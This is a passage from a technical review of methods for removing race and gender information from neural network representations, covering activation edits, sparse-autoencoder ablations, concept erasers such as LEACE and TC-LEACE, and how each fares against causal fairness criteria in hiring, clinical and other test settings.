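Earlier experiments, in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success. Nguyen and Tan tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on short, invented profiles for university admissions and hiring. Each admissions profile gave a name, a grade average, and the numbers of activities and recommendation letters. Names suggested that the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or white.

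Their bias score counts differences between races in either direction, which can cancel out in an average gap. For each set of qualifications, or profile, they record the yes-or-no decision under each of the four races and take the standard deviation of the four decisions. They average this over all profiles and multiply by 100. A profile contributes 0 if all four decisions agree, about 43 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma's original admissions score of 13.54 means that between 27 and 31 percent of profiles received a decision that varied with the applicant's race or particular name.

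Nguyen and Tan used Distributed Alignment Search to find 500 directions, in a 2,048-dimensional space, that carried race at the last token of the prompt. They then edited the model by replacing each applicant's values along those directions with the average over all races. The table shows the results for Gemma. The first two rows use directions learned on the task being tested, and the last three apply directions learned from admissions to a new setting.

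| Test | Bias score before | Bias score after | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | 55.4% | 60.4% |
| Hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Hiring, with admissions directions | 7.28 | 2.67 | 65.6% | 69.8% |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 40.9% | 3.8% |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.32 | 4.83 | 53.6% | 74.1% |

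In the first row, the edit cut the bias score by 57 percent, but between 11 and 13 percent of profiles still received varying decisions. The remaining bias also changed direction. Before the edit, Gemma admitted 62 percent of applicants with white names and 49.75 percent of those with Black names. Afterwards, it admitted 57.5 percent of applicants with white names and 62.75 percent of those with Black names.

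The bias scores for the new settings make the edits look more effective than they were. When the same information appeared as a bulleted list, the edited model rejected nearly everyone, so its decisions could hardly differ by race. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, replacing the entire layer with its average worked almost as well (5.05) as replacing the race directions (4.83), so the benefit may have had little to do with race. Even in the more successful transfer to hiring, deleting 500 random directions lowered the score to 3.95. With LLaMA, the edit reduced bias in admissions by 32 percent but failed in hiring.

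Deleting the race directions instead of averaging them lowered Gemma's admissions score to 2.60. In hiring, it produced a perfect score of 0 because the model rejected every applicant. Several anti-bias instructions had the same result, as did deleting random directions. A model that rejects everyone satisfies every criterion in the hiring example, including counterfactual fairness, since changing a candidate's race cannot change the answer. Reports of fairness scores should therefore include the acceptance rate and preferably a check that the model still distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones.

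It is unclear why Karvonen and Marks's edit transferred so much better. They used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, compared with 2 or 3 billion in the other study, and they edited a single direction per attribute at every layer instead of hundreds of directions at one layer. Neither study varied these choices one at a time.

### A failure on clinical notes

A later test outside hiring gives more reason for caution. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders on two Gemma-2 models given hospital notes. They found a dictionary unit that was active on phrases such as "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Increasing its activity made the models much more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent. As in the hiring experiments, race never appeared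 in the models' written explanations.

Deleting this unit helped with a simple task, in which the model invented a patient with a given condition. The share of invented patients with cocaine abuse who were Black fell from 88 to 46 percent, compared with 64 percent with an instruction to avoid stereotypes. For uterine fibroids, the share fell from 99 to 73 percent, compared with 84 percent with the instruction.

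Ahsan and Wallace then gave the models real notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They changed only the patient's stated race in each note, so the test again measured a direct effect. Calling a patient Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 0.51 for uterine fibroids and by 0.18 for gestational hypertension. This time, setting seven race-related units to zero in the smaller model and nine in the larger one shrank the two gaps by only 0.05 and 0.03. The edit made no difference in the other three tasks, one on cocaine abuse and two on pain treatment. Deleting units in five layers at once did not help either. A one-sentence instruction to make no assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks, although it overcorrected in the cocaine task.

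Their explanation is that a model may represent race in one place for a simple task but spread it out and mix it with medical concepts when reading a long note. If so, deleting more units would also remove clinical information. Alternatively, the units may capture only part of the race signal, since editing dictionary units doesn't change whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Someone would have to try Karvonen and Marks's edit on the same notes to distinguish these explanations.

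Other work also suggests that single units matter little. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) set 100 features to zero, one at a time, in each of three kinds of model component. No single deletion reduced the likelihood of stereotyped sentence completions by more than 2.38 percent. Depending on the component, 41 to 51 percent of the deletions made them more likely.

### Stereotypes without candidates

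An edit that reduces stereotyping could also leave a model unable to recognize race or gender when a task legitimately requires it. Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether stereotyping and recognition can be separated in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model lists of eight names or professions and told it to label each item with a race or gender. Labeling names tests recognition because the names have known demographic associations, while labeling "engineer" or "nurse" tests stereotyping because a profession has no race or gender. In another task, the model labeled professions with a level of education.

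Shan and Mueller measured bias in the profession tasks as the distance between the model's labels and a reference distribution:

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(c) log [P(c)/R(c)]

P(c) is the share of a profession's labels that fall in category c, and R(c) is the reference share. The reference share is equal across categories for race and gender, and comes from American labor statistics for education. The distance is zero when P and R match.

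The top 100 dictionary units in each layer were set to zero. The units were ranked either by attribution (their estimated effect on the output) or by correlation with the label.

| Units removed | Names labeled correctly | Distance for the same attribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, race | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race, by attribution on names | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race, by correlation on names | 95.2% | 1.125 |
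| None, gender | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender, by attribution on names | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| None, education | – | 1.692 |
| Education, by attribution on professions | – | 2.969 |
| Education, by correlation on professions | – | 1.172 |

Removing race units chosen by attribution reduced racial stereotyping by 34 percent and lowered recognition by 2 points. For gender, the reduction was 6 percent, with no loss of recognition. Removing race units chosen by correlation increased stereotyping. In the education task, removal by attribution instead increased the distance by 75.5 percent, because the edited model assigned a bachelor's degree in nearly every case. Its labels for teachers went from 75 percent bachelor's and 25 percent master's degrees to all bachelor's. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse": the model gives the most common answer once it has lost the information it used to distinguish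 professions.

The race results also varied by profession. Labels became much more even for engineers and sheriffs but less even for janitors and carpenters. When Shan and Mueller had the model write the label before the word instead of after it, every race edit increased racial stereotyping and reduced recognition. A change of format also undid the benefit in Nguyen and Tan's experiments.

The units that worked best were not obviously about race. Those Shan and Mueller describe were active on dates, numbers, programming code and scientific terms. They interpret these as signs of formal language, which the model associates with competence, and through competence with race. This is plausible, but such general units might also affect the labels by disturbing the model's output more broadly. Removing attribution units made the output about 30 percent less predictable to a second language model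 on average, though only 3.4 percent less for the race edit in the table. A separate test supports their interpretation for gender. In 240 sentences where a pronoun conflicts with the usual gender of an occupation, removing gender units raised the model's accuracy at identifying whom the pronoun referred to from 69.6 to 79.6 percent.

None of these experiments tests a causal fairness criterion. Shan and Mueller's interventions on the network are causal, but their tasks involve no decision about a candidate whose race could be changed. A model could assign race labels to professions evenly and still prefer white names when it screens résumés. Conversely, a model that ignores names when screening might still label most engineers Asian. The measured bias also depends on the reference distribution, and the same race labels could count as more or less biased if they were compared with labor statistics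 instead of equal shares.

### Racial information behind equal decisions

Some unedited models already pass a name-swap test, so it is unclear whether they have anything to delete. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.27 percent of the applications with white names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. On average, the name had almost no direct effect, but the decision differed in 22 pairs, 12 in favor of the white name and 10 in favor of the Black name.

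The average difference in activations between the two versions grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then shrank to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of this difference to the activations for 32 approved applications with white names. In the middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all the approvals into denials. Shifting the activations for Black names in the opposite direction had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, this asymmetry was reversed.

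They conclude that testing outputs alone is insufficient, because the hidden difference can still influence decisions. The experiment supports a weaker claim. A push of 40 times the natural difference shows that the model could be made to use the signal, while the name swap shows that at its natural size the signal rarely mattered on these prompts. But results depend heavily on the prompts. Karvonen and Marks produced a hiring gap in Gemma-3 12B, among other models, by adding details about the employer. Deleting the race signal might therefore prevent a bias that a plain test doesn't reveal. Deleting it with a sparse autoencoder would be difficult, because Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers this way and found no unit that clearly represented race.

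Fuentes and Mueller found a similar mismatch in hiring, where competence scores differed between demographic groups but hiring rates showed no significant gap. They built a second competence direction from pairs of job-relevant and irrelevant résumés, and steering Llama-3-8B negatively along it cut the hiring rate from 95.3 to 2.7 percent. They did not test an edit that removes the demographic differences in competence scores. Such an edit would be harder to justify than deleting race, because a screener needs some representation of competence.

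The causal criteria concern decisions, so a difference in activations does not itself violate them. It is better treated as a warning that another prompt might produce a biased decision.

Training also changes how much a model uses this information. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 29 models choose between paired candidates in 177 occupations, using résumés that stated race, gender and disability status. Models with alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms, selected women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men. They selected Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones and disabled candidates 6 percent less often than nondisabled ones. In ten comparisons of the same model before and after this training, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about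 fivefold, and the disability penalty about two-and-a-half-fold. Gao and colleagues likewise found that models favoring Black names tend to favor women's names.

Part of this growth may have occurred because alignment training made the models respond more to the résumé in general. Before the training, the models barely responded to qualifications, and the training increased the weight on every qualification by 235 to 352 percent. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat more, by 396 and 413 percent, but the disability penalty grew less, by 152 percent.

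Wang and colleagues also traced the shift inside one model, Olmo-3-32B. They changed a candidate's stated group and measured how far the resulting change in activations pointed toward selecting the candidate. In the deeper layers, alignment training raised this measure for women and Black candidates and lowered it for disabled candidates. An edit fitted only to race and gender, as in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, may therefore leave the disability penalty in place.

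The direct effect also depended on the rest of the résumé. Aligned models gave women and Black candidates more credit for the same skills and experience, but alignment training also added a penalty for these groups when the résumé listed no work experience. A name-swap test on experienced IT workers could therefore give a different result from one on school leavers, even for the same model and employer. Wang and colleagues did not edit any model, so it is unknown whether one edit would remove both effects.

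### Which criteria the experiments tested

Set against the criteria from the hiring example, the evidence on edited models is concentrated at the narrow end.

| Criterion | What a test has to change | Evidence from edited models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No direct effect | The name or stated race | Small average gaps in Karvonen and Marks; partial success in Nguyen and Tan; little change on clinical notes in Ahsan and Wallace |
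| No proxy discrimination | Each proxy, with nothing else altered | One line about a college, in Karvonen and Marks |
| No unresolved discrimination, or path-specific fairness | Everything race affects except the admissible qualifications | None |
| Counterfactual fairness | Everything race affects, including qualifications | None |

Methods that fit an edit to counterfactual records, such as the one by Anderson and colleagues, target the criteria in the lower rows, but the hiring experiments here do not test those criteria. A path-specific test would compare an actual résumé with one in which the name, clubs, address and other inadmissible details all change together, as they would for a person of another race. Changing one detail at a time can miss effects that arise only in combination. For example, a Black-sounding name or a historically Black college might not affect a model's output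 on its own, but the two together might. The résumés that Yu and colleagues generated from population statistics would be a good starting point because they preserve the links between such details.

Existing results suggest that Karvonen and Marks's edited models fail counterfactual fairness wherever race has affected how much experience people could get. The models respond little to names and, as far as one test can show, to colleges that signal race. If this holds for every inadmissible detail and the models still reward experience and skill, then race still affects scores through qualifications, with no opposite effect left to cancel it. The same is true of the screener in the hiring example once its name and club features are deleted. Better results on name swaps and proxies are therefore stronger evidence that an edited model fails counterfactual fairness.

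## Proxies that survive the removal

In the hiring example, deleting the name feature leaves an effect of 0.4 through the club. Race can keep affecting decisions through correlated facts like club membership, but also because the model still represents race elsewhere. A second feature can carry the same information, the model can hold it in a form that the edit does not reach, or later layers can compute it again from the text.

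### How race keeps acting after the deletion

LEACE equalizes only averages. If a neuron h is 0 for every Black candidate and is 1 or −1, equally often, for white candidates, LEACE finds nothing to remove. The next layer can recover race with two units that turn negative inputs into zeros, a standard operation in neural networks:

max(h, 0) + max(−h, 0) = |h|

The sum is 1 for every white candidate and 0 for every Black candidate. This affects decisions only if the network already contains such units or someone retrains it, because editing activations does not change the later layers' weights.

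A network may also store race twice. Suppose the screener infers race from the name as F₁ and from an alumni network as F₂, and uses whichever value is larger:

S = Q + 0.4P + 0.6 max(F₁, F₂)

If F₁ and F₂ are both 1 for a white candidate, setting either one alone to 0 leaves the score unchanged. An engineer who tests one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters, although deleting both lowers the score by 0.6.

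Signals split among many weak features are hard to find for a similar reason. Only 4.3 percent of the hospital notes in Ahsan and Wallace's dataset mention race, so a model mostly has to infer it from other details. The best single dictionary unit for identifying Black patients had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. AUROC is the chance that the unit ranks a random Black patient above a random white one, so 0.5 is guessing. No race-related unit changed the log-odds of a "yes" by more than about 0.07 on average, far less than the largest racial gap. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how gender stereotypes and factual gender overlap inside models, also found that ablating only the stereotype neurons was not enough to change a model's final predictions.

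The text itself is another source of information about race. Each layer of a language model can copy information from any earlier token, including the candidate's name. If engineers remove race at the last token in layer 10, layer 11 can copy it from the name again. Editing every token in layer 10 may not be enough either, because the activations at the name still distinguish Tamika from Emily, and a later layer can compute the racial association again. Karvonen and Marks avoided much of this problem by editing every layer and token. McGrath and colleagues had found a related effect in factual recall, which they named the hydra effect. After they deleted one attention layer, a later one partly compensated.

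Finally, some facts correlate with race but have their own features in the network. A screener may use a postcode because it predicts commute length, and deleting a race direction would leave that calculation intact. Karvonen and Marks's edit worked on college affiliations, but it isn't guaranteed to work on postcodes. In these cases the network may contain no hidden copy of race, and the correlation comes entirely from where people of different races live.

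### Whether the attribute is readable and whether the decision uses it

Researchers test whether race can still be read from the activations by training a separate predictor, called a probe. They test whether the decision still depends on race by changing something and rerunning the model. The results can differ in either direction. A screener that gave the name feature a weight of zero would contain a perfect record of race and never use it. After LEACE in the hiring example, no probe can read race from the edited activations, but changing the name still moves the score by 0.9.

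A small experiment illustrates how information can survive in a network without affecting its output. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built networks that compress sixteen input features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained the networks to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while leaving the compression step fixed. The AUROC of B's output for detecting B fell to 0.504, close to chance. Restoring a single number in each network, the constant added to B's output, raised the AUROC to 0.820, compared with about 0.85 before the training. When they let the compression step change as well, restoring the constant no longer helped (0.501), and the score of a linear probe on the compressed numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. The same training goal can therefore hide a feature in one network and largely remove it from another, even though their outputs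 look the same.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) combines the two questions in one definition. A program has proxy use of race if some intermediate computation is associated with race and also influences the output. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues first developed the idea to protect private facts, such as a pregnancy, in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017).

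Datta and colleagues illustrate proxy use with a bank that knows applicants' postcodes. Suppose two postcodes are white, two are Black, and all four have equally many applicants. If the bank lends only in the white postcodes, its decisions depend on whether a postcode is white, which is a proxy for race. If it lends in one white and one Black postcode, postcode still determines the outcome, but the test the bank applies is unrelated to race, so there is no proxy use. Datta and colleagues also describe a bank that hides its proxy by making offers to people who have little interest in a loan. For example, it might approve interested applicants from white areas and uninterested ones from Black areas. If half of each group is interested, approval rates are equal, even though the bank still uses a proxy for race.

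To allow for imperfect proxies, they measure the association between an intermediate value X and race A as

d(X, A) = 1 − [H(X | A) + H(A | X)] / H(X, A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty left about X once A is known. The association is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 if X and A are independent. For it to be high, X and A must each predict the other. If predicting A from X were enough, almost any model would fail, since a complete résumé usually contains enough to predict race, while race predicts very little of the rest of the résumé. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when one replaces a person's X with that of another randomly chosen person and keeps everything else the same. For the bank that lends only in white postcodes, the association is 1 and the influence is 0.5, because half of such replacements switch the type of area. The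 hidden proxy has the same association and influence.

This definition suits neural networks because engineers can access their intermediate computations. An engineer would record the value of a neuron, direction or dictionary unit on many résumés from people of known race and measure how strongly it is associated with race. They would then copy the value from one résumé into the model's computation on another, let the model finish, and count how many decisions change. Unlike an ablation, this uses only values that the component actually takes.

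*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) extends the definition to linear models and notes that counting changed outputs suits classifiers. For the numerical score in the hiring example, one can measure influence by the average squared change and association by the squared correlation with race.

| Component | Association with race | Influence after deleting the name feature | Influence after LEACE |
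| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name feature | 1.00 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Club | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Qualification | 0.06 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

Deleting the name feature stops the model from using the name as a proxy, but the model still uses the club as one. LEACE leaves both proxy uses in place, although it makes the groups' average scores equal, much as the bank's approval rates are equal despite its hidden proxy. Qualification is also somewhat associated with group membership and strongly influences the score, and no formula distinguishes it from the club. Datta and colleagues leave that distinction to human judgment, since their definition of proxy discrimination requires a person to have found a particular proxy use inappropriate.

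Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on the function a program computes can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once, because combining the program's steps into one function can cancel out a proxy. Their own definition therefore depends on how the program is written, so two networks that make identical decisions could get different verdicts. This is a drawback, since an employer may reasonably care more about the decisions than about how a network computes them.

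Searching a network is also much harder than searching a short program. Their algorithm checks every subexpression in turn, and a layer of 4,000 neurons has about 8 million pairs, not counting larger sets or directions. They acknowledge that many weak proxies could together have a large influence even if none exceeds the threshold. The search can therefore give good evidence that a network contains a proxy, but little evidence that it contains none.

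### What probes recover after erasure

A well-known warning about superficial removal comes from research on word embeddings, an older technology that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two methods for removing gender from them. The first method took a gender direction based on pairs such as "he" and "she" and set each neutral word's value along it to zero. The second trained new embeddings to concentrate gender in a single number, which could then be dropped.

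Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words, judged by the original embeddings, and clustered them into two groups without using gender labels. The clusters matched gender for 92.5 percent of words after the first method and 85.6 percent after the second, compared with almost 100 percent before. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words identified the gender association of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy after the first method and 96.5 percent after the second. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it stayed close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier could use such cues to learn to favor men, even if it were "oblivious" to gender.

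The clustering result suggests that the remaining gender information could be recovered linearly, although these figures are sometimes taken to show that it survived in a nonlinear form. The boundary between two clusters of this kind is flat, so a linear predictor could also have separated them. The methods had removed one direction and left others, a gap that LEACE closes on the data used for fitting. The experiments involved no decisions, so they show only that a classifier could use the remaining associations.

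Nonlinear erasers are designed to remove what LEACE leaves. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) looks for a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations, not just the average, the same in every group. LEACE has to remove only one dimension for an attribute with two values. The nonlinear method lets engineers choose how many to remove. Removing more dimensions hides the attribute better but loses more of the other information.

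Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how far earlier erasers fall short by training several nonlinear probes on erased text representations and reporting the most accurate. They compared its accuracy with a baseline of always guessing the more common group. On BERT representations tuned for the task, the best earlier eraser left the probes 14 points above this baseline for gender in professional biographies, and 12 and 13 points above for race in two sets of tweets. (The race labels were inferred from dialect, not self-reported.) Without the tuning, the gaps were 8 to 12 points. Their method, Obliviator, brought the probes down to the baseline in every case. It repeatedly transforms the representation to reduce a statistic that reaches zero only when the representation and the attribute are fully independent.

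Removing the attribute this way lowers accuracy on the task. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced this loss with a simpler design in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. One network compresses the activations into a code Z, and a second rebuilds the activations from Z and the attribute. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt activations and dependence between Z and the attribute. Since the second network receives the attribute separately, Z needs to hold only the other information in the activations. They compared the two methods on the biographies, where the task is to identify a person's profession. All figures are approximate percentages, taken where the two methods have about the same gender accuracy.

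| Source of the representations | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| LLaMA | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

The ranges for Obliviator cover versions that used the profession labels during erasure and versions that didn't, whereas Simai and colleagues' method never used them. They describe the 56 percent for BERT as roughly chance, but the 63 percent for LLaMA suggests that some gender information remained.

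These results show that nonlinear erasure no longer has to destroy most of what is useful in a representation. They apply to fixed representations with a new classifier trained on top. None of the experiments edited a language model partway through its computation, where later layers could read the name again. A nonlinear eraser also removes the attribute's traces from correlated facts, and Simai and colleagues' guarantee assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. When that assumption fails, they point out, no method can both erase the attribute perfectly and preserve everything worth keeping. They state that concept erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

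### Leakage among people with the same label

A stricter test checks whether any information about race remains among equally qualified people. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this conditional leakage: information about the attribute among people with the same task label, beyond what the label itself reveals. An extreme case is a neuron that is 1 if a person is either white or qualified but not both, and 0 otherwise. If half of each group is qualified, the neuron alone provides no information about race, but among people known to be qualified, it identifies race exactly.

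He and colleagues proved that removing the overall association can make some conditional leakage unavoidable. If the attribute and the label are associated, a representation that keeps its linear signal about the task cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each label.

The proof needs only averages. Suppose 60 percent of white candidates and 40 percent of Black candidates are qualified, and a score averages 1 for qualified people and 0 for unqualified people, whatever their race. White candidates then average 0.6 and Black candidates 0.4. Overall guardedness forbids this difference. In general, if the shares of qualified people are π₁ and π₀ and the score averages g₁ for qualified people and g₀ for the others, the difference between the groups is

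(π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀)

This is zero only if the two groups have the same proportion of qualified people, or if qualified and unqualified people have the same average score.

A useful linear score can satisfy overall guardedness only by treating equally qualified people differently. It could add 0.2 to every Black candidate's score, so that qualified candidates average 1.2 if they are Black and 1 if they are white. Or it could leave unqualified people at 0 and give qualified Black candidates 1.5. Either way, both groups average 0.6. A matching result proved by He and colleagues covers full independence and scores of any kind, so a stronger eraser does not avoid the conflict.

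He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are strongly associated, with a collapsed lung in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without. They edited the representations from RAD-DINO, a model for chest X-rays, and then trained predictors of the tube (attackers) and of the diagnosis. The table gives AUROCs on new patients.

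| What the predictor detects | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tube, among all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with a linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, with a linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, with a nonlinear predictor | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

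The LEACE version would have passed two common audits. A linear probe on the data used for fitting scored exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. The attack on all images scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771.

LEACE also made the linear diagnosis much worse, and 73 percent of the loss came from comparing images with a tube to images without one. The hiring example shows why. The 0.2-point adjustment shrinks the average distance between qualified white and unqualified Black candidates from 1 to 0.8. When a qualified candidate is compared with an unqualified one of the other race, the qualified one is more often white, because qualification is more common among white candidates. In the X-rays, collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated became harder to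 detect than untreated ones.

The results also held for ordinary photographs. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the one to hide. After LEACE, linear attackers averaged 0.538 to 0.554 on new images across four image models. Nonlinear attackers who knew the task label averaged 0.860 to 0.900, and 91.5 to 97.3 percent of the original conditional leakage remained. The attributes in most pairs were only weakly associated, so the theorem explains little of this leakage. The main cause is that LEACE does not block nonlinear attackers. The leakage available to linear attackers did grow with the strength of the association, as the theorem predicts.

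Their remedy, TC-LEACE, calculates how the activations vary with the attribute separately within each label group, then removes those one or two directions with the same formula as LEACE. It leaves the difference between people with and without the label in place. Fitting TC-LEACE requires each person's label and attribute, but applying it requires neither. On the X-rays, it cut the loss in linear diagnosis from 0.176 to 0.042 with almost the same conditional leakage to the strongest attackers. On CelebA, it had an advantage only for strongly associated pairs, and over all pairs it did not pass the significance test that He and colleagues had set in advance.

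TC-LEACE does not stop nonlinear attackers, and it needs enough people in every combination of label and attribute. The fitting data had about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, which is very few for a representation with 768 numbers. That probably explains why the linear attacker did slightly better on new patients after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. An employer with few applicants from one group would have the same problem.

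### From privacy to fairness

He and colleagues write about privacy in a hospital that shares representations with researchers, who should learn only the diagnosis from them. The theorem applies directly to hiring because it concerns averages and does not depend on why the attribute is hidden. They note that overall guardedness is the linear counterpart of demographic parity, and that guardedness within labels is the linear counterpart of equalized odds, which requires equal treatment of people with the same true outcome.

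The attack results apply less well to fairness, because a privacy breach occurs as soon as someone can read the attribute, whereas unfairness requires a decision that uses it.

Using TC-LEACE also assumes that the association between the attribute and the label is morally permissible. This is reasonable when the label is a diagnosis, but if the label comes from prejudiced managers' ratings, the eraser will preserve their prejudice.

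In the hiring example, one can let qualification play the part of the label and remove only the information about race that qualification does not already predict. This leaves the score

1.12Q + 0.4P − 0.4F

The total effect of race is then 0.56, all of it through qualification. The effects through the name and the club cancel, so the average inadmissible effect is zero, but changing a name still changes the score by 0.4. Compared with LEACE, the edit gains path-specific fairness but loses counterfactual fairness, and it still fails the requirement of no direct effect.

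### When the proxy is also a qualification

An engineer might delete every feature that correlates with race if some proxies survive every edit. In the hiring example, qualification is one of those features, and deleting all three gives every candidate the same score.

Part of this problem lies in how networks store information. In Samanta and colleagues' experiment, features A and B lay in opposite directions along the same line, so removing B's direction removed A's as well. The average squared error in reconstructing A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0457, and LEACE did almost as much damage (0.0440). They also proved that if the directions for A and B have a cosine of ρ, where 1 or −1 means that they lie on the same line, any linear edit that removes B and leaves A intact must stretch some activations by a factor of at least

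1 / √(1 − ρ²)

The factor is 2.3 when the cosine is 0.9 and 7.1 when it is 0.99, so noise in those activations grows too. No such edit exists when the cosine is 1 or −1.

Better representations can avoid some of this damage. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how much erasing one concept reduces the readability of another. They then transform the representation to separate the two before applying an existing eraser. This raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 points at a similar level of leakage. Akbari and colleagues found that fully erasing gender from DeepSeek's representations reduced profession accuracy only mildly when their method could use the profession labels. They suggest that the trade-off often reflects what a particular model has learned rather than a real-world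 link. The loss also depends on the data used for fitting. Erasing race reduced accuracy in recognizing mood more when they made one dialect far more common among happy tweets and the other among sad ones.

No representation can separate facts that are linked in the world. The race unit that Ahsan and Wallace found also activated on preterm labor and gestational hypertension, conditions that are more common among Black patients and that a doctor needs to know about. They point out that an interpretability tool loses much of its purpose if someone must work out whether each clinical concept is a proxy for race.

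Hiring has the same difficulty wherever race has affected who could gain experience. In the hiring example, a perfect eraser can keep at most U = Q − 0.5A from the qualification Q, where U measures how a candidate compares with others of the same race. If Q were years of experience and the job required five, the employer could not tell from U alone whether a candidate had enough.

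## Edits designed to satisfy a causal criterion

An engineer can also choose a causal criterion first and then look for a change that meets it. Most criteria require an estimate of what a person's record would have looked like if their race had been different. Existing methods differ mainly in where they get that estimate, and several test a weaker criterion than the one they start from.

### Steering with altered records

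Anderson and colleagues tested their method on TabPFN, a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that makes predictions from tables instead of text. They used two tables of records, one on young children who might have a urinary tract infection and one on criminal defendants in Florida who might reoffend within two years. They made one set of altered records by changing only race, and another in which Llama 3 8B, a small language model instructed to avoid stereotypes, also revised related details.

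Anderson and colleagues used the causal graph only to filter revised records. An algorithm called LiNGAM estimated from each table which columns affect which others, and the researchers discarded revised records that broke these links. This removed 32 percent of the children's records and 23 percent of the defendants'. LiNGAM assumes that effects are linear and that no hidden variable affects two columns, so the graph may be wrong.

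Their fairness score is the average, over people, of

|P(Ŷ | x′) − P(Ŷ | x)|

Here x is the real record, x′ is the altered one, and P(Ŷ | x) is the predicted probability of infection or reoffending. The score is zero only if nobody's prediction changes, so opposite effects on different people cannot cancel. The edit is meant to lower this score. It takes the difference between the second-to-last layer's activations for real and altered records, rescales it to length 1, and adds 75 times the result to that layer's activations. The table shows the results in percentage points.

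| Altered records behind the direction | Tested on | Change in fairness score | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children, race only | Children | −15.4 | −5.5 |
| Children, race only | Defendants | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| Defendants, race only | Defendants | +16.5 | −2.5 |
| Defendants, race only | Children | −12.5 | −1.0 |
| Children, revised by Llama | Children | −2.1 | 0 |
| Children, revised by Llama | Defendants | −1.8 | −2.0 |
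| Defendants, revised by Llama | Defendants | −4.6 | −0.6 |
| Defendants, revised by Llama | Children | −8.8 | 0 |

The score improved in seven of the eight cases. The revised records gave smaller improvements, with little loss of accuracy. Anderson and colleagues suggest that changing race alone can produce unrealistic records, so the resulting direction partly reflects how unrealistic they are.

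It is less clear that the edit removes race. Ablation gives every record the same value for the feature, but steering adds the same amount to each record's value, so the real and altered records differ as much as before at that layer. In the hiring example, adding a constant to every candidate's name feature would raise all scores equally and leave the gaps between candidates unchanged. Any improvement in TabPFN must therefore come from the later nonlinear steps, perhaps because probabilities change less once they are close to 0 or 1.

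Anderson and colleagues also report that the improvement came mainly through the direct effect of race and not through correlated features. Their formulas do not support this reading, because they split the effect by whether it passes through the chosen layer's activations, not by whether it passes through other columns of the record.

The score tests for a direct effect when the pairs differ only in race. With revised pairs, it approximates counterfactual fairness, but the approximation is only as good as Llama's estimates of how race affected other facts, such as a defendant's number of earlier offenses.

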